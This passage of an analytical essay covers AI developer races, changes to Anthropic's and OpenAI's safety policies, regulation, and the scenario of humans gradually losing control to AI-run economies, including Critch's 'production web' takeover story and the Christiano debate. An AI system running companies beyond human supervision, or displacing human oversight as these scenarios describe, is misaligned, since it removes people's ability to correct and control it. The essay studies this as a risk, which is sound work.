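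| Developer's choice and its rival's | 50% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Unsafe against safe | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 |

At a 50% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A sanction strong enough to make both developers safe raises their payoffs from 0.375 to 0.50. At a 20% risk, the same change lowers their payoffs from 0.60 to 0.50, because the gains from faster work outweigh the occasional disaster. At this speed, making both developers safe raises their payoffs only if the risk is above one third. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of the research, therefore warns that sanctions applied regardless of circumstances can suppress beneficial innovation.

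"Beneficial" here rests on a simplifying assumption that a disaster makes the developer lose its gains but harms nobody else. If it also harms the public, sanctions are justified for a wider range of risks. A regulator would still need to know roughly how large the risk is, and recent experience suggests that even the developers find this hard to establish.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a *responsible scaling policy*. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and specified safeguards for each. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the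 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

The promise always had an exception based on what rivals did, and Anthropic later widened it. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version of the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

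OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further: instead of starting from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, it now starts from more modest ones and promises stricter ones only in certain situations. For instance, protection against theft by state-backed hackers became a recommendation to the whole industry. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version as of early December 2026. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold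 for automating AI research. The last row covers all cases outside the other three.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay if necessary |
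| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless, or its safety is unknown | No promise to delay |

Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause in any situation and would "strongly consider" doing so. But the last row describes the most dangerous situation in the race model. The first row also resembles the model, in which the leader takes only the precautions its lead allows.

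### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic calls the underlying difficulty a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do leading safety research. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also describes a failure of feedback. Its models had begun to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. With such uncertain evidence, the case for action by other companies or governments was weak, and governments had moved slowly. Anthropic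 was also unsure that it could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged the highest standard "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund report a further reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its latest model had not reached this threshold, but wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident of that. The new policy, published two weeks later, dropped that threshold and kept a higher one. The timing doesn't establish a motive, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. It does show that the safeguards depended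 heavily on Anthropic's judgement of its own models.

In this case of constraint adaptation, the developer is changing rules it wrote for itself. The halibut council also kept revising its rules, but those rules governed other people. Competitors and the public have no vote on changes to Anthropic's policy. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission.

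### Critics of the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund note that many people had thought the promise to pause was binding, and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

They also argue that the promise was useful even if Anthropic might have broken it. Releasing a dangerous model would have attracted public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a believable warning to governments. A report in which a company admits a high risk but justifies the release will not have the same effect. Other companies may also weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic as the reason.

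Even so, Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest than to retain a promise it won't keep. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. But it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must submit a report to outside reviewers only in limited circumstances.

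That seems a fair assessment, though it probably gives too little weight to the effect on rivals. In the race model, how careful a team is depends on what it expects the others to do. A developer that announces in advance that it may not slow down in a close race gives the others less reason to slow down.

The new policy has already been applied to automated research. Its threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the increase. In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady overall rate would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In November METR, an outside evaluator with access to non-public data, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's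 models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in an investor filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. A document published a day before the filing had stated that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the filing relied on what the company expects of future models, so both statements can be true. If a highly capable model is close, the first two rows of the table may soon apply, and both require Anthropic to know how far along its competitors are and how careful they have been.

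### Laws, accords and a hotline

An outside authority can bind a company's rivals as well, which the company's own promise can't do. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform these laws. However, a duty to publish a framework is weaker than a duty to keep risk low, because a company could in principle comply by publishing an undemanding framework.

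The European Commission gained stronger powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission detected one violation in four, the expected fine for a large company would be at most 0.75% of turnover, which may be small compared with the value of being first. Losing access to the European market would usually cost more. The rules apply to every company that offers its models there, so a careful developer doesn't fall behind competitors in that market by complying. The rules have much less influence on systems that a developer uses only internally or sells only outside Europe.

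The United States has relied more on voluntary agreement. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An audit could still reveal which company is cutting corners, which would help customers and rivals respond even if the government did not.

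That month the American and Chinese governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A hotline can keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not penalize anyone for causing the accident.

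Amodei wants Congress to go further by requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and by limiting the speed of development. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports to China. The race model shows how these two aims could conflict. With a lead of 0.3 and a hostility of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. If export controls widen the lead to 0.4 but raise hostility to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5. If hostility stays at 0.5, the wider lead raises the safety level to 0.8. The model doesn't predict which outcome is more likely, and the controls improve safety only if the leader uses its lead to take precautions.

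### Is it really a race to the bottom?

Amodei argues that safety can help a developer attract staff and customers, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", whereas the race model assumes that safety only slows the developer down. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but he accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real".

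Customers will reward a developer for reliability they can see. A company whose agents delete a client's files will lose that client, so safety and sales don't conflict in such cases. But a buyer gains very little by choosing the developer least likely to cause a global disaster, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Reputation therefore seems a better safeguard against everyday failures than against catastrophes.

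In the race model, publishing a safety method that halves the speed developers lose for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling $\mu$. The first table shows that doubling $\mu$ from 2 to 4 lowers the risk from 42% to 23% for two hostile teams that know each other's skill. For five hostile teams that don't know anyone's skill, the risk falls from 60% to 20%. A team that wants to win has a reason to keep secret its methods for making AI more capable, but much less reason to hide a method that makes a rival's victory less dangerous.

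Legal liability would change the payoffs more directly. Suppose the developer that causes a disaster also loses an amount $L$, measured relative to the value of success. When nobody knows any team's skill, the earlier calculation becomes

$$s=\frac{L+\mu(1+L)/n}{e+L}.$$

With $\mu=1$, $e=1$ and $L=1$, two teams raise their safety from 0.5 to 1, and five teams raise theirs from 0.2 to 0.7. Liability has this effect only if a court can establish who was at fault and the company can pay. A bankrupt developer can't cover the damage from a pandemic, so liability probably works best for accidents that are serious but well short of catastrophic.

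The evidence doesn't establish that competition has made AI systems less safe over time. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, a burden it considered reasonable, and some other companies have introduced similar filters. Competition has more clearly affected what companies promise to do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it can't keep risks acceptably low. Nobody can observe how cautious these companies would have been without rivals, so safeguards could have improved every year and still be weaker than a single developer would have chosen.

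## Whether competition in an AI-run economy could leave humans without influence

AI developers racing one another may release systems that don't work as intended. A longer-term worry concerns systems that work well, and that companies and governments adopt for sensible reasons. Some researchers think people could gradually lose control of the economy and the state this way, without anyone planning it. The loss would harm everyone, including the owners and officials who took each step. One researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem" in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

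Most versions of the argument need five premises:

1. AI systems become able to do almost every job, including running companies and government offices, better or more cheaply than people.
2. Competition makes companies and governments hand these jobs over, because those that keep people in charge fall behind.
3. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. They will serve people less as that need disappears.
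4. The tools people use on purpose, such as votes, ownership, strikes and laws, grow too weak to make up for this.
5. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they can no longer afford to reverse it.

Nobody has yet seen an AI-run economy, so the argument relies heavily on stories and historical comparisons, though simple calculations can test parts of it.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story about a "production web". Companies buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software turns out to be able to do most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies strike deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually the automated companies in materials, construction and utilities, together with robot-run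 factories, can make everything they need among themselves. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous severance pay. Any company that stopped automating would lose its business to those that continued.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, but every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a process that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. If the production web works like this, fixing one company or one AI system won't help much, since another will take its place.

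In the story, feedback, enforcement and changes to the rules all fail. Feedback is misleading because goods are cheap and plentiful, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. Enforcement fails because the companies pay each other in digital currencies that auditors can't trace, and because courts that judge competition cases by consumer welfare find no harm. Regulators change the rules to demand detailed reports, but some countries relax theirs to attract automated companies. Those countries boom, and the others follow or lose importance. By the end, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down, and they use up the farmland, the drinking water and finally the oxygen.

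A reviewer of the post objects that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may revolt.

Experts also disagree about the first premise. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes how AI could hollow out jobs, gradually reshape them or create new ones, and notes that all three could happen at once. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. That fits the early part of Critch's story, but equally fits a future in which people stay in charge. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its results on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their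 first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced.

### Would loyal AI systems warn their owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the main objection in an online exchange with Critch. He argued that competition explains why companies produce a lot, but not why the proceeds would stop reaching their shareholders. An AI chief executive that wants what its owners want should tell the board when things are going wrong. It should also be willing to work with other companies' systems to prevent a disaster that none of them wants. If food or oxygen ran short, it should work to secure them. On this view, the scenario could happen only if the AI systems don't follow their owners' wishes, and the best remedy is to build systems that do.

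Critch answered that the boards themselves would choose to stop meeting with their AI chief executives. At first the AI meets the board regularly, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to proceed without consulting them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts that. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. This is an ordinary social dilemma, and it can occur even if every AI system does as it is told.

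Critch added that almost perfect obedience may not be enough, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But the calculation assumes that small errors accumulate uncorrected. Regular board meetings would correct them, so the outcome again depends on whether the boards keep meeting.

An agreement among boards would be hard to sustain. Antitrust law, which Critch mentions, makes competitors wary of agreements. Pricing agents keep prices high without one, but each can see what the other charges. Outsiders can hardly see how closely a board supervises its software. If lapses are rarely discovered, only very patient boards would keep to an agreement. A law requiring human approval of major decisions, backed by inspections, would make restraint much easier. The story therefore depends not only on competition but also on boards failing to agree and legislators failing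 to help them.

The two also disagreed about who would win such a contest. Critch suggested that the production-minded parts of rival societies might cooperate better than the societies do. Christiano asked for an example, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would lose business. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But that is an ordinary bargain, and it doesn't explain why companies that care only about production would win.

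### How fast people's share could shrink

Christiano's other reply was that looking after people costs too little to matter. He estimated that if most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income and you reinvest 95%, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. In the simplest growth model, where wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, your share falls by less than a third.

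The same model can include the delay that human supervision causes. Let $h$ be the share of wealth that people guide, directly or through companies they supervise. AI systems that nobody guides control the rest, which grows at rate $g$. Human-guided wealth grows at the lower rate $kg$, because people consume some of their income and take time over decisions. Suppose a government also moves a fraction $\tau$ of the AI-run wealth to people each year. Then

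$$\dot h = (1-h)\big[\tau-(1-k)\,g\,h\big].$$

Without the transfer, this is the replicator equation from the models of changing resources, and $h$ declines towards zero. With the transfer, it settles at

$$h^*=\frac{\tau}{(1-k)\,g},$$

or approaches 1 if that is smaller. The table gives the size of human-guided wealth relative to the rest, compared with its starting level, when there is no transfer. The last two columns give people's long-run share of all wealth when the government transfers 1% a year.

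| Growth rate of human-guided wealth, relative to the rest | No transfer, after the rest grows 100-fold | No transfer, after the rest grows 10,000-fold | 1% transfer, AI-run growth of 10% a year | 1% transfer, AI-run growth of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 83% | 69% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 63% | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| 75% | 32% | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 20% | 4% |

Christiano's example is close to the top row, where people lose little. If supervision halves the growth rate, as in the bottom row, Critch's worry looks reasonable. So the dispute is largely about how much human supervision slows a company down, and neither offered a measurement. A small, regular transfer stops the decline in every row, although faster growth requires a larger transfer. Christiano pointed out that ordinary taxes already move far more than this from savers to spenders. He thought wars and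 insecure property rights were more obvious dangers than slow competition.

People can grow richer while they lose influence. In the bottom row, without a transfer, human-guided wealth has grown 100-fold by the time AI-run wealth has grown 10,000-fold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* when people can no longer afford what they need. If the price of land rose in line with AI-run wealth, people could buy only 1% as much land as before, despite being 100 times richer. The same would hold for energy or anything else whose supply can't grow.

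People who already own land or shares would be better protected, and many see capital ownership as the way to protect everyone. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is only an analogy, and it supports relative disempowerment much more strongly than absolute disempowerment, since many aristocrats stayed rich. It still suggests that property keeps its owners influential only if they own the assets that drive the new economy's growth. Property and transfers also depend on a state to enforce them.

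### Why states and cultures serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions serving their interests both explicitly, through actions such as votes, strikes and boycotts, and implicitly, because institutions depend on them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, so they have reason to educate them and avoid enraging them. Soldiers can refuse orders, and citizens can stop cooperating. According to the paper, the need for educated and capable citizens helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies.

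This dependence works like a punishment in a repeated game, because people can withhold something the government wants. If AI systems generate most of the tax revenue and run the police and the army, people can still vote but have much less to withhold. Similarly, companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

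The closest historical comparison is the *rentier state*, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of by taxing its citizens. Such governments often have less need to answer to the public and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions, as many countries that adopt AI will. Pensioners also do little paid work, yet they vote and receive a large share of many governments' budgets. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that even an oil state needs human soldiers. AI could remove both protections, and there is no historical precedent for that.

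Democratic governments could act while voters still have leverage, by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who once funded the government would then depend on it for money, so it would gain leverage over them as they lost leverage over it. That is a good reason to prefer shares that people own outright over payments that a government can stop, but it doesn't show that a government would stop the payments.

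Voters could also fail to act because their own views change. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think that limit could disappear if AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates. Their one concrete example is "Sydney", the unstable and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models behave like it. This did little harm. It shows that AI systems can pass on a pattern of behaviour that nobody chose to spread, but it is very weak evidence that they could turn a population against its own interests.

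### Fast companies and slow regulators

Regulators could come to depend on the technology they regulate. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems what the law is and how to write new laws, and officials to use AI to review decisions that AI has made. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how people could gradually lose the ability to do without AI. In its hypothetical example, senior radiologists who rely on AI get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors it misses. The AI learns from the radiologists' confirmations of its suggestions, so feedback no longer reveals those errors.

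A "solipsistic" AI system is one whose developers trained it as if the world would not react to it. Once people start using such a system, they change their habits, organisations change their rules and developers retrain other AI systems. These reactions happen at very different speeds. With AI, an organisation can make a policy change in days that might otherwise take months, while new skills, laws and customs may need years.

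A small calculation shows why the gap matters for enforcement. Suppose companies need $a$ months to find a way around a rule, and the regulator then needs $r$ months to close the gap. The rule works for a fraction

$$\frac{a}{a+r}$$

of the time. If companies need 24 months and the regulator 12, that is two thirds. If AI cuts the companies' time to one month, it drops to 8%. A regulator that uses AI to respond within a month gets back to one half, so it has a strong reason to rely on AI even if that makes its own decisions harder for people to check. Alternatively, legislators can write rules about results instead of methods. Liability for harm, for instance, is harder to get around than a ban on a particular technique, which makes $a$ larger.

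Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that companies with harmful AI will lose customers or face action from regulators. They answer that such pressure works only when people can tell who caused the harm and can respond before the damage builds up. They also worry about lock-in, because by the time the harm is undeniable, people may have built too much around the technology to remove it. They propose institutions that can settle disputes between AI systems as fast as those systems act, and tools that give people options instead of deciding for them. They argue mostly from reasoning and from examples such as pricing software, rather than from a measurement of lost influence.

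In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. This is evidence that a government can, for now, stop a leading AI system within a day, though Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* presents it as evidence that AI is outrunning the institutions that govern it. Stopping a system would be much harder once hospitals and power grids relied on it. In one version of Critch's story, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

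A country with many prosperous consumers can apply its rules to whatever companies sell there, as the European Union does with AI models. Unlike the countries in that story, it does not have to relax its rules to attract business. This works only as long as its people have money to spend, so it too depends on the link between work and income, or on something that replaces that link.

### Time to respond

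Kapoor and colleagues think that human and organisational change, more than AI progress, will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption lags decades behind invention in many areas where safety matters. But in the 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues also ask how to make drug testing faster, call for serious institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

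Slow adoption of AI mainly weakens the premise that people will respond too late. Competitive pressure remains, because a company can still gain by cutting out whichever human step slows it down. Some of those steps also give people a say. A drug regulator's review, for example, delays a treatment but also allows the regulator to reject it. The kind of reform Kapoor and colleagues want would have to speed up the review while keeping the power to reject treatments.

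Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of humans gradually losing influence contain only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that people would organise and fight over AI, and that expecting it to take over could cause an abrupt social upheaval before it did. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss how the state, the economy and culture might restrain one another, and why that could backfire. But their reasons show only that resistance could fail. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and attitudes. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, though after a great many deaths.

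People would resist sooner if they had a clear warning, but wages may not provide one. Kulveit and colleagues include a graph, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before it is complete. Voters who judged by their pay would see no problem for most of that time. The graph shows a possible path and isn't a forecast, but it is a good argument for tracking more than wages. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become.

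They also propose mandatory human oversight, limits on what AI systems may own and higher taxes on AI revenue, but regard these measures mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. That seems too gloomy about taxes, since a transfer of 1% a year would slow the AI-run economy only slightly, and in the model above it is enough to keep people's share from vanishing. Governments would have to keep collecting it after they no longer needed their citizens' work, and the model doesn't cover whether they would.

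Estimates of the overall risk are personal judgements. Critch, who did not derive his numbers from a model, put the chance of a gradual loss of control that ends in human extinction at 10% or more in the 2021 exchange. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate in which he put the chance of a similar outcome at 50%.
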